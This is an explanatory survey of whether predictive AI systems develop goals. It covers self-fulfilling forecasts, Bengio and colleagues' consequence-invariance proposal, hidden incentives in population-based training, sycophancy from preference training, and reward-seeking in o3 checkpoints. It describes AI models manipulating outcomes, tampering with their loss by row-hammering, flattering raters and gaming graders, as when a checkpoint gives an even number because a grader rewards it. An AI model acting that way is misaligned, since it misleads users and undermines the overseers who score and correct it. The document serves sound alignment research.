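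The standard reply is that evolution has given animals expectations that a dark room would violate. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2015) describes a creature that at some level cannot help predicting that it will have food, warmth and company. When it gets hungry in the dark room, the hunger is itself a prediction error. In Vance's example of blood sugar, if the body cannot revise its prediction of a certain level, it can remove the error only by eating. To explain curiosity, Clark suggests that evolution and learning can build in a tendency to seek moderate novelty. He cites an experiment in which seven- and eight-month-old infants were most likely to look away from very predictable or very unpredictable events.

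The reply works, but it relies on something other than accuracy. A prediction of food that persists through a famine and sends the animal out to search plays much the same role as a desire for food. Clark himself doubts that such built-in expectations are really predictions and compares them to the way skin heals.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that newer versions of the theory have explicitly reintroduced desires. Their title refers to David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In the older versions, optimistic predictions that resist revision drive behaviour. In the newer ones, the agent scores courses of action by how much they would reduce its uncertainty and how well they would bring about the outcomes it prefers. Such an agent can believe it is in one state while wanting to be in another.

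Junker and colleagues also report an objection to the older versions. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can drive action only if it persists despite evidence that the person is thirsty and not drinking. But it should give way as soon as the person learns that the water is contaminated. A theory with separate beliefs and desires explains this easily, because the person can stop wanting the water and keep the rest of their beliefs. Without desires, the prediction would need an enormous list of exceptions.

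Designers of artificial agents face the same problem. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a learning agent that would choose the least informative actions if its preferences simply favoured whatever its world model was already sure of. To avoid this, the designers change a scaling parameter during an early "wandering phase" so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model.

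The standard reply would not apply to an artificial predictor whose only goal was low future error. It would have no evolved need for food or company, so nothing would make the dark room unattractive to it. The bank run is a smaller example of the same problem, since a run with a probability of 0.95 is easier to forecast than one with a probability of 0.2. The predictor's designers could add preferences for other outcomes, but that would give it more goals.

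### Is the most likely answer a goal?

The answerer's rule also maximises something, so the answerer may have a goal. It gives exactly the answers that an agent would give if it valued being right and believed that its answers had no effects. This seems to be enough to meet the usual definition of a rational agent.

Some philosophers describe human belief in similar terms. In accuracy-first epistemology, the basic good for beliefs is closeness to the truth, and the rules of rational belief are means to that end. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, retell a case by Hilary Greaves that poses a problem for this view. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there.

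If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is to assign each a probability of 0.5, for an expected Brier penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could make herself certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out. She could then predict them perfectly, and her total penalty would be 1, for the one child she denies. Someone whose goal was a low total penalty would take this deal. (Under the log loss she would not, because certainty in a falsehood costs an infinite amount, but Konek and Levinstein note that a similar case exists for every measure of accuracy.)

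Greaves concludes that accuracy-first epistemology gives the wrong verdict, because denying a child in full view is plainly irrational. Konek and Levinstein agree about Emily but defend the theory. They argue that we judge actions by what they cause and beliefs by how well they fit the world. Adopting a false belief might be a good action for someone who wants only accuracy, but the belief would still be a bad one. After taking the deal, Emily would know that beliefs that included the first child would be more accurate than her own. Yet if she adopted them, the other children would become unpredictable again and her accuracy would fall.

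An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the distinction. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in her record. The list and the record may contain the same words, but the list is meant to guide the shopping and the record to describe it. Now suppose the detective secretly swaps the margarine for butter to make her record correct. She is then interfering with the shopping, not just recording it.

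The answerer is like the detective who only writes things down. Its answers can be right or wrong by some standard, as a calculator's can, and you could call that standard a goal. But it gives the answerer no reason to prefer a world with a bank run to one without. The objection about staying switched on and acquiring resources applies only to a system with a stronger kind of goal, one that ranks possible futures. The error-minimiser has such a goal, because it ranks futures by how small its errors would be in them.

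The distinction is harder to maintain once a predictor can gather its own evidence. A bank forecaster that only reads a file doesn't choose any actions, but one that can telephone the bank must choose whether to call. It would usually call to get a more accurate answer, so accuracy begins to guide its actions, and a call asking whether depositors are leaving could start a rumour. Bengio and colleagues would allow such tools only to reduce the error on the current question, would treat the results purely as evidence, and would not let training teach the predictor to steer the world through its calls. They leave the decision to call to the scaffold, ordinary program code around the predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can inspect. Those rules would have to account for the risk of starting a rumour, even when a call is made only to gather evidence.

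## Why training on fixed data does not reward influence

Developers could use the same loss formula to train an answerer, which reports what the evidence supports, or an error-minimiser, which picks the answer that will be most accurate once people have read it. The error-minimiser can get a lower loss than the answerer only if the model's answers can change the targets. This is the main reason to think a model can learn a great deal about the world without learning to steer it.

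### The argument step by step

Training on fixed data is training in which every target was settled before the model gave its answer. The argument about it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The model's answer cannot change the target.
2. Given the current parameters, each update depends only on the question, the answer and the target.
3. Therefore no setting of the parameters gets a lower loss because of what its answers would cause.
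4. Therefore training exerts no pressure towards answers that steer the world.

Suppose a training record describes a bank that, in 1893, lost 2 per cent of its deposits amid bad news and then had a run. The model gives the run a probability of 0.6, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters. Now suppose an engineer publishes the model's training answers in a newspaper, and the 0.6 starts a panic at a bank today. The outcome in the 1893 record is still a run, so the prediction minus the truth is still −0.4. Gradient descent makes exactly the same changes, because no number in the calculation depends on the panic.

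Suppose two models, A and B, give identical answers to every training question. After deployment, a newspaper asks both for the probability that a bank will fail, and the bank's depositors will read the forecast. Model A answers 0.2, which is the probability the evidence supports. Model B answers 0.95, which starts a run that makes the bank fail. The two models had the same training loss, so training did not reward B for the run its answer would later cause.

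If B also exaggerated during training, it would do worse than A, because the outcomes are already settled and a manipulative answer would only be inaccurate. For a type of old record in which 60 per cent of the banks had runs, answering 0.6 gives an expected log loss of 0.67, while answering 0.95 gives 1.23.

### Postdiction

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, calls this kind of learning "postdiction". A postdiction is a guess about something that has already happened but that the guesser has not seen, such as the answer printed at the back of a book, whereas a prediction is about the future. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned by guessing the next word of existing texts. The training program hid each word from the model, but the word had already been written, probably years before, so the model's guess could not change it.

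Byrnes thinks brains mostly learn this way too. Suppose someone opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver. By the time the brain registers the surprise, light from the screwdriver has already reached the eye. Learning from a prediction about the future takes more effort. Suppose a passenger predicts at 8:00 that a train due at 9:00 will be early, and it arrives at 9:15. To learn from the error, the passenger has to work out what they should have expected from what they knew at 8:00, which people seldom do. When developers train a model on predictions about the future, an hour or a month passes between the prediction and the outcome, and in that time the prediction may affect the outcome.

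Postdiction can still produce a good forecaster. Byrnes argues that as a model learns from its prediction errors, it makes fewer of them and anticipates events earlier. The bank forecaster learns only from past runs, but people can still ask it about next quarter.

Whether training can reward influence depends on whether a prediction can affect its outcome, and dates matter only as a guide to that. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that some predictions of future events also cannot influence their outcomes. Developers could safely train a model on its forecasts of next year's eclipses, because the forecasts cannot affect the moon's motion.

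A model might also choose outputs that make its later predictions easier, such as a dull first sentence that makes the second easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore specifies a "myopic" predictor, which makes the best prediction it can at each step without choosing early outputs to simplify later ones. In pretraining, choosing outputs this way has no benefit, because the next input always comes from the real text, whatever the model predicted. A commenter on an earlier post by Byrnes, *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, added that gradient descent works against any habit of thought that makes the current answer worse, even if it would help with later ones. This does not guarantee that the trained model is myopic, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* separately discusses how likely that is.

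### Tampering with the score

The premise about updates describes the training program as its developers wrote it, but the program runs on a physical machine, and a model could conceivably interfere with it. Byrnes considers row-hammering, in which a program accesses certain memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring cells change. Suppose some parameter values happen to make the model do this and overwrite the stored loss with zero.

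Training by trial and error would reinforce the fault, because it changes a parameter slightly and keeps the change if the stored loss falls. But neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates the slopes by applying calculus to the loss formula. In the bank example, the slope of −0.8 came from the prediction (0.6), the truth (1) and the input (2). The loss itself, 0.51, was not used, so overwriting it with zero would not have changed the update. In Byrnes's notation, f(θ) is the loss that the formula defines for parameters θ, and F(θ) is the number that the computer stores. Backpropagation uses the slope of f, not of F. A model that happens to trigger the fault is therefore as likely to stop triggering it as to continue.

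This protection is incomplete. Row-hammering could also corrupt the calculation of the slopes, although Byrnes doubts that this would make the fault more reliable from one step to the next. Developers often save several versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest recorded loss. This small-scale trial and error would favour a version that had falsely lowered its recorded loss.

### No pressure is not proof of absence

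The argument is about what training rewards, but a model may also do things that training never rewarded. In the discussion of the post, Byrnes says that training "incentivises" a behaviour if doing it a little improves a model's score and doing it more improves the score further, so that gradient descent tends to build it up. Training on fixed data does not incentivise influence. But Byrnes calls it "dicey" to conclude that a model will never do something merely because training does not incentivise it. The behaviour may help in a way researchers have overlooked, be a side effect of something useful, or be simple enough to arise by chance.

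Training favoured neither model A nor model B, because their losses were the same. It also doesn't favour an answerer over an error-minimiser, because the two give the same answers to training questions when the data are fixed. Anyone who expects gradient descent to produce the answerer therefore needs a further reason. One possible reason is that the answerer is simpler, but critics dispute this.

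Expected consequences could also affect a model's answers by mistake. Byrnes imagines a model that fills a gap by trying out each possible answer and judging how plausible the resulting story is. Suppose the model predicts that a run on a certain bank would force the government to nationalise every bank in the country. Nationalisation seems implausible, so the model lowers its probability of a run. If it has good evidence of a run, it should raise its probability of nationalisation instead. The model's answer depends on what would follow from the run, even though the model is not trying to prevent nationalisation. Byrnes once thought that this possibility ruled out an absolute guarantee against manipulation. By 2021 he regarded it as one of many reasoning errors that a model would make early in training and gradually overcome.

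Bengio and colleagues first wrote that the predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about, in the introduction to a paper released in early July 2026 by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. In the version dated 14 July, they changed this to "is given no stake". The later wording is more accurate, because developers can withhold a reward, but that alone does not show that the model has no preferences. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

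### The posterior as the only target

In the formal version of the argument, the target of training is the posterior P_n. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J, which gives every possible predictor Q a score, such that

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

The only perfect predictor is therefore the one that answers every question with the posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because its answer is that probability, with no separate policy for deciding what to report.

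The target is also settled for questions about the future. Nobody knows yet whether a certain bank will have a run next quarter, so there is no outcome to check the forecast against. But the prior and the dataset already determine the posterior probability of a run, say 17 per cent, even if nobody has calculated it. The objective penalises the predictor for departing from 17 per cent, whatever the bank later does.

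The paper states what J must achieve and leaves the full algorithm to later work. It suggests that J could combine a score for how well the predictor explains the dataset with a score for its predictions about the future, given those explanations. A "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat certain numbers as constants when calculating slopes, prevents the second score from altering the explanations. Without it, training might change the predictor's explanation of why banks failed in 1893 because the new explanation made next year's forecasts score better.

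### The ban on rewarding consequences

Bengio and colleagues also restrict three parts of the training process: the objective, the rule for updating the parameters, and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model. None of these may favour one predictor over another because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" effects of its published answers.

The ban on using realised consequences means that developers may not publish forecasts and then score the model by what happened. They also may not use predicted consequences, for instance by having the model estimate during training how many bank runs its forecasts would cause and then adjusting it to cause fewer. The word "desired" rules out a bonus for forecasts that keep banks safe. The ban applies even when the developers' intentions are good, because a predictor trained to prevent runs would learn to choose its answers for their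 effects, and nobody could then trust its figures as predictions.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account, states the rule more broadly. No utility function over the effects of the predictions may make a difference to the trained model or to any update during training. This also rules out training for expected accuracy on future questions, since a model could improve that accuracy by changing the future.

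The predictor may still learn about consequences. Its users will want to know whether a drug would harm patients or whether a forecast would empty a bank. If a published forecast does cause a run, the developers may record the run and add it to the dataset for a later round of training, where it is one more settled fact. (Repeated rounds of this kind raise problems of their own.)

### Published answers as interventions

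The predictor must be able to represent publication to answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the predictor's estimate, Q(y | x), from the number the system releases, Q̃(y | x). They treat the release as an intervention, written do(Q̃(y | x) = q), which means something outside the model sets the released number to q.

Intervening on a forecast is different from observing it. A reader who sees that a careful forecaster has published a 0.95 probability of a run on a bank can infer that the bank's accounts look bad. If a printing error had changed the number to 0.95, readers could learn nothing about the accounts from it, but it could still frighten depositors. So an intervention in the question may change the predictor's probabilities for future events but must not change its probabilities for past events. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask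 the predictor how likely a run would be if its answer were 0.95, even if it would otherwise give a different answer. The question supplies the answer to be published, so the predictor does not choose it. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem.

During training, the predictor may also work through chains of events that include its own released answers. Bengio and colleagues require that no training signal flow back through those answers into the predictor. The biased coin from the previous section shows why. Its chance of heads was q = 0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5), where p was the published probability. If training follows the effect of publication, the slope of the expected Brier penalty with respect to p is

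2(p − q) + 0.2 × (1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − q) comes from the forecast's inaccuracy. The other term exists only because publishing p changes q. At p = 0.75 the forecast equals q, so the inaccuracy term is zero, but the other term is −0.1. Gradient descent therefore raises p to about 0.83, the overconfident forecast with the lowest expected penalty. If training treats q as a constant at each step, only 2(p − q) remains, and p settles at 0.75.

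### Consequence-invariance

The ban forbids training to favour a predictor *because of* certain consequences, but "because of" is hard to express mathematically. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a related property, consequence-invariance, that does not refer to reasons. A predictor, or its training, is consequence-invariant if it treats alike any futures that are indistinguishable given the evidence and the prior.

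Imagine two banks, North and South, with identical accounts and histories, and a prior that treats them alike. List every possible future with its probability. Then exchange the two banks in every future, including in any forecasts that the predictor publishes there. The past is the same as before, and each future has become another future with the same probability. This is an example of what Bengio and colleagues call consequence shuffling: a reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. They write σ for a shuffle, and σy for the shuffled version of a statement y. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

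Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

An invariant predictor must give North and South the same probability of a run. The probability it gives to a run at North if the newspaper prints 0.9 for North must also equal the probability it gives to a run at South if the newspaper prints 0.9 for South. A predictor that skewed its answers to protect South would break this rule. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly describe a goal-directed agent as breaking an existing symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal.

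Many shuffles exist wherever the future depends on chance. In the paper's causal models, randomness comes from fair coin flips, and swapping heads and tails for any set of future coins is a shuffle. Where the past fully determines an outcome, no shuffle can change it, so the property does not constrain that outcome.

An objective is invariant if Q and its shuffled version σQ always get the same score. A training process is invariant if a step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as a step from σQ to σQ′. Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the predictor at every stage. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly give North and South different probabilities simply because it is still inaccurate.

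### Why the posterior has this symmetry

By Bayes' rule, a posterior probability is one prior probability divided by another:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(x and y and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n the dataset. Now replace x and y with their shuffled versions. The dataset belongs to the past, which a shuffle leaves unchanged, so D_n stays as it is. The top of the fraction has become the prior probability of the shuffled version of "x and y and D_n", and the bottom has become that of the shuffled version of "x and D_n". But a shuffle preserves the prior probability of every event. The top and the bottom therefore keep their values, and so does the posterior probability.

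Suppose the worlds that fit the dataset have a total prior probability of 0.01, and those in which North has a run account for 0.0017 of it. The posterior probability of a run at North is then 0.0017 divided by 0.01, or 17 per cent. After the exchange, the worlds that fit the dataset still have a total prior probability of 0.01, and those in which South has a run account for 0.0017 of it, so the posterior probability of a run at South is also 17 per cent.

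The proof would fail if published answers could affect the dataset, because a shuffle of the future might then change D_n. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by allowing only causal models in which no published answer affects the training records. This condition formalises the premise that the targets were settled in advance.

Invariance excludes a typical breach of the ban, though it does not make a predictor accurate, since one that answers 0.5 to every question is also invariant. Suppose that forecasters A and B are equally accurate, but J gives A the lower loss because deploying A leads to a run at South, while deploying B leads to one at North. If we swap the two banks, the shuffled version of B, σB, leads to the run at South, so an objective that rewards runs at South must give it the lower loss: J(σB) < J(σA). But if J is invariant, J(σB) = J(B) and J(σA) = J(A), so J(B) < J(A). This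 contradicts the assumption that A had the lower loss, so an objective that rewards runs at South cannot be invariant. Bengio and colleagues present this as a claim with a supporting argument, not as a proved result.

### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes the probability that the marker will go right. The chance of a step to the right then equals the published number, except that it cannot go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast within these limits is self-fulfilling, so a forecaster could steer the marker without ever publishing a wrong probability.

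The relevant shuffle is a mirror image around 0. It exchanges left and right, flips the coins that decide each step, and replaces every published probability p with 1 − p. If the prior treats all sets of published forecasts as equally likely, this preserves the prior. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the marker's position. If b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 is the predictor's pull to the right, the condition becomes

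b(−z) = −b(z).

At 0 this gives b(0) = 0, so the predictor may not pull either way. The table shows the published probability of a step to the right for three ways of steering:

| Position | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Towards 3 or −3, whichever is nearer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

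For an invariant predictor, the probabilities at z and −z must add up to 1. A predictor that steers towards 3 breaks this rule, because its probabilities at 1 and −1 add up to 1.5. It also publishes 0.75 at position 0, where the rule allows only 0.5. The same reasoning rules out steering towards any single target other than 0.

The mirror symmetry stops a predictor from favouring one side, but the predictor can still control how far the marker strays from 0. Steering towards 0 satisfies the symmetry, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Steering towards 3 or −3 does too, because the marker is equally likely to end up on either side. The effect of steering towards 0 can be large. If the forecaster always publishes 0.5, the marker is on average about 8 steps from 0 after 100 moves. If the forecaster steers towards 0, in the long run the marker spends about 78 per cent of its time at 0 or one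 step away. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly accurate. If the number line stood for changes in a price, an invariant predictor could hold the price near its starting level.

Other shuffles can close such gaps. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random shift after deployment makes every position equally likely at the start. Changing the shift is then a shuffle that moves every position, so an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any particular one. The amount of protection depends on how many shuffles there are and on whether the predictor's limited language of questions can express the alternatives. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

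### The prior, testing and the missing link

In the random walk, the mirror image counted as a shuffle only because the prior did not favour any of the forecasts the system might publish. Suppose instead that the prior gave probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that steer towards 3. The posterior would then contain those forecasts, and they would be correct. Since the posterior is always invariant, they would now pass the test they failed before, although they would steer the marker exactly as they did then. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They want a broad prior with no slant towards particular outcomes. If someone designed the prior or selected the data to produce a certain effect, the target itself could steer events, and they assume that nobody has done so.

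Consequence-invariance is also hard to test from outside. The earlier test for agency changed one effect of an answer, such as whether it would appear on a front page. To show that a predictor violates consequence-invariance, a tester must find a shuffle that moves the events in question, which is difficult except in toy examples. Exchanging two real banks would mean exchanging their customers, their towns and everything else the banks affect, without changing any probabilities. Even if the tester found a suitable shuffle and the predictor's answers differed, the cause might be ordinary error. Bengio and colleagues therefore offer the property as a specification for designers, and say that they may eventually want a weaker version for training.

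The connection between the ban and the symmetry is also incomplete. From the argument about forecasters A and B, an invariant objective appears to satisfy the ban, at least in typical cases, but an objective can satisfy the ban without being invariant. If training included ten times as many questions about North as about South, it would still reward no consequence, but an error about North would increase the loss more than the same error about South. Bengio and colleagues propose giving a question and its shuffled versions equal weight in training. That would make the objective symmetrical, but learning might still be asymmetrical, because gradient descent works on a network's parameters, and a change that is easy for the network to learn may have a mirror image that is hard to learn. They also have not yet established whether the two-part objective with its stop-gradient satisfies the formal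 requirement.

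## Training that does reward influence

The argument that training on fixed data does not push a model towards influencing the world assumes that the model's answer cannot change the target, and that each update depends only on the question, the answer and the target. Several common training methods break one or both of these assumptions. A commercial chatbot, for example, is first trained to predict the next word in existing text, but its later training uses ratings and rewards that depend on what it writes. Forecasting systems that keep learning after release may also train on events that their own forecasts affected.

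### Learning from data the model has shaped

Suppose a newspaper prints the bank forecaster's figures every morning, and every evening the developers train the model on what happened to the banks, a practice called online learning. One morning the model gives a bank a 0.95 probability of a run. Depositors read the figure and withdraw their money, the run enters the training data, and gradient descent raises the model's probability of a run for similar banks. The model's answer has changed its training target, so the premise that its answers don't affect its targets is false here.

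Even so, gradient descent does not reward the model for causing the run. The update uses the outcome as a fixed value of 1, just as it would for a run in 1893. With the biased coin, online learning of this kind therefore settles on the accurate forecast of 0.75 rather than the overconfident 0.83.

Online learning can still do harm because it will preserve a harmful forecast that the model happens to start with, although it does not search for one. In the earlier bank example, 0.95 and 0.2 each proved accurate when printed, so the new data would match whichever figure the model printed.

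A model's answers can also change which questions it faces later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that predicts what each visitor will click. It could become more accurate by learning more about its visitors, or by showing articles that drive away the unpredictable ones. In the paper's terms, an incentive is "present" if a behaviour would improve the model's score, and "hidden" if the learning algorithm would learn that behaviour no more often than by chance. Gradient descent on each day's clicks normally hides the incentive to drive visitors away, because having more predictable visitors tomorrow does not affect today's update. But developers unaware of a hidden incentive may reveal it by making a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure.

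### Choosing among versions

One such change is to deploy several versions of a model and keep the most accurate. Suppose ten cities use different versions of the bank forecaster. As in the earlier example, a version that prints 0.95 causes bank runs and has a lower average loss than one that prints 0.2. After a year the developers compare the losses and copy the version that prints 0.95 to all ten cities.

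No gradient calculation included the depositors, but the choice of version depended on what they did. Both premises fail because each version's answers affected the outcomes it was scored on, and the score covered a whole year, so an answer given in January could get credit for making June's outcomes easier to predict.

Such selection can happen without a formal procedure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of an AI agent as a population whose members survive or disappear depending on whether people reward their actions. A company that withdraws forecasting models when customers complain is also selecting among versions, even if nobody there thinks of it as training.

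### Testing for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out which training procedures reveal a hidden incentive. In one, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Within a single round, the best prediction for both is zero. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round is certain to be zero. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average loss of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

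Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The models now often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, although the loss formula was the same. This happened more often with large populations and short intervals. In a large population, some copy is likely to make the high prediction by chance, and selection then spreads it.

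The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues made the agent count only its current reward, so it should always defect. With ordinary training it did, but with population-based training and a large population it often cooperated.

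Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon did not fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so has a higher reward. To check this, they tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward from each action, without any selection among versions. In three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, its estimates mostly reflected rewards of 0 for continued cooperation and −0.5 for continued defection. Setting a system to maximise only its immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will learn to do so.

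The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative.

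The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and their loyalty to the site depends on how much they like the top article. Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders with and without population-based training in 20 trials, using populations of 20 and selecting every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the mix of users changed faster and their interests changed more. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60 per cent they caused less, which suggests that the incentive affects only fairly accurate predictors.

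Krueger and colleagues wrote the users' reactions into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real recommenders drive people away. But it shows that changing how models are chosen can increase a model's influence on its users while the measure of accuracy stays the same.

### Two forecasts that would both come true

If either of two forecasts would come true once published, repeated retraining might favour the one whose outcome is easier to predict. The online post *Predictors as Agents* argues this using an example of two colleagues at an AI laboratory. Bob suspects that Alice is plotting against him and asks the laboratory's predictor what she will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. According to the post, the predictor would forecast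 whichever outcome was easier to predict. In an extreme case, a very capable predictor might find a speech that makes everyone who hears it repeat it and then do something else just as predictable.

The author later concluded that this argument was wrong. Suppose the model gives the two forecasts, A and B, probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. If it chooses which to publish at random according to these probabilities, each forecast comes true as often as the model predicted, so the next round of training has the same probabilities as its target. If the model predicts the details of B well and those of A badly, training improves its predictions of A's details but does not shift any probability from A to B, even though always publishing B would give a lower loss. The author still expects forecasts that are easier to learn to end up with more probability, but considers this a bias in learning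 rather than optimisation.

The retraction holds for training that treats recorded outcomes as constants, as ordinary next-word training does. It also depends on how the model publishes its forecasts. If the model always published the more likely forecast, A would come true every time, and retraining would raise A's share to 100 per cent, even though B is easier.

The shares can also move if the forecasts do not always come true. Suppose the model publishes either "run" or "no run" for many identical banks, and "run" proves right 95 per cent of the time and "no run" 80 per cent. If "run" makes up a share p of the forecasts, the share of banks that have runs is

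0.95p + 0.2(1 − p).

Retraining moves p towards this figure until the two are equal, at p = 0.8. The more reliable forecast becomes more common because "no run" fails more often and each failure adds a run to the data, but its share stops rising at 80 per cent.

Selection among versions removes even that limit. Suppose 70 per cent of versions always publish A, 30 per cent always publish B, and those that publish B always score better. If each round replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, the share that publishes B rises from 30 per cent to 50, 70, 90 and finally 100. The original argument is then correct, although no version has changed its forecast to get a better score.

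### Human approval

In preference training, a model writes several answers to a question, people choose the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. Suppose a worried depositor asks whether a bank is safe, and the bank's accounts support a 17 per cent chance of a run. One answer is that figure, and another is that there is nothing to worry about. If the people rating the answers prefer reassurance, training will make the model more reassuring.

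When a model is trained on people's reactions to its answers, the premise that an answer cannot change its target no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues object to this kind of training because it explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them, as a current example of misalignment. Krueger and colleagues describe how a model could also score better by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

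Developers often collect people's choices once, train a second model to predict them, and use it to rate the first model's new answers. Those answers cannot change the recorded choices, but if reassurance persuaded the original raters, the rating model will probably reward it too. Training still favours answers for their expected effect on a reader, although it rewards effects on banks or depositors only if the ratings reflect them.

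Human feedback does not always cause this problem. If raters can check each answer against a settled fact and score only whether it is right, training on their feedback is much closer to training on fixed data.

### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

Reinforcement learning can reward influence more directly. The model acts, a program turns the result into a reward, and training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more probable. There may be no correct answer to compare with the model's output, only a result that the output helped cause. If the reward measures events in the world, neither premise holds.

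The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads in one common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more probable. Let π be the share of attempts that show a certain behaviour, and g the amount by which they outscore the others. The log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), then grow at a rate of approximately

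2κηgπ(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

The formula is the same whether a score rises because the model does the task better or because it has influenced events. Suppose a forecaster gets a reward of 1 if its published forecast proves correct. For the banks above, "run" earns 0.95 on average and "no run" earns 0.8, so g is positive for "run", and the share of "run" forecasts keeps growing towards 100 per cent, whereas under ordinary retraining it stopped at 80. Similarly, if forecasts about Alice earned rewards for accuracy and B scored better than A, the share of B would rise from 30 per cent towards 100. The retraction of *Predictors as Agents* therefore does not apply to this kind of training.

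How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. According to the formula, the log-odds of a behaviour grow about 25 times faster if it appears in half of all attempts than if it appears in 1 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the behaviours a model showed before reinforcement learning helped to predict those it showed afterwards, but that some became much more or less common. Including how much reward each behaviour earned improved the predictions. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic simulates how a model's starting point affects this training and illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

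Reinforcement learning need not reward effects on the world. If a bank forecaster answers questions about 1893 and its reward is the log score on the recorded outcomes, the targets are as fixed as in ordinary training. Training is more likely to reward effects on the world when the model can take actions before it answers, because it might find a way to reach the program that calculates its reward.

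### Models that pursue reward

The best evidence comes from language models that are not pure predictors. OpenAI's o3, for example, was first trained to predict the next word, then trained by reinforcement learning to reason, write code and carry out tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its work) rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to them. In one case, when a user asked a late version for a random odd number and stray text next to the request indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

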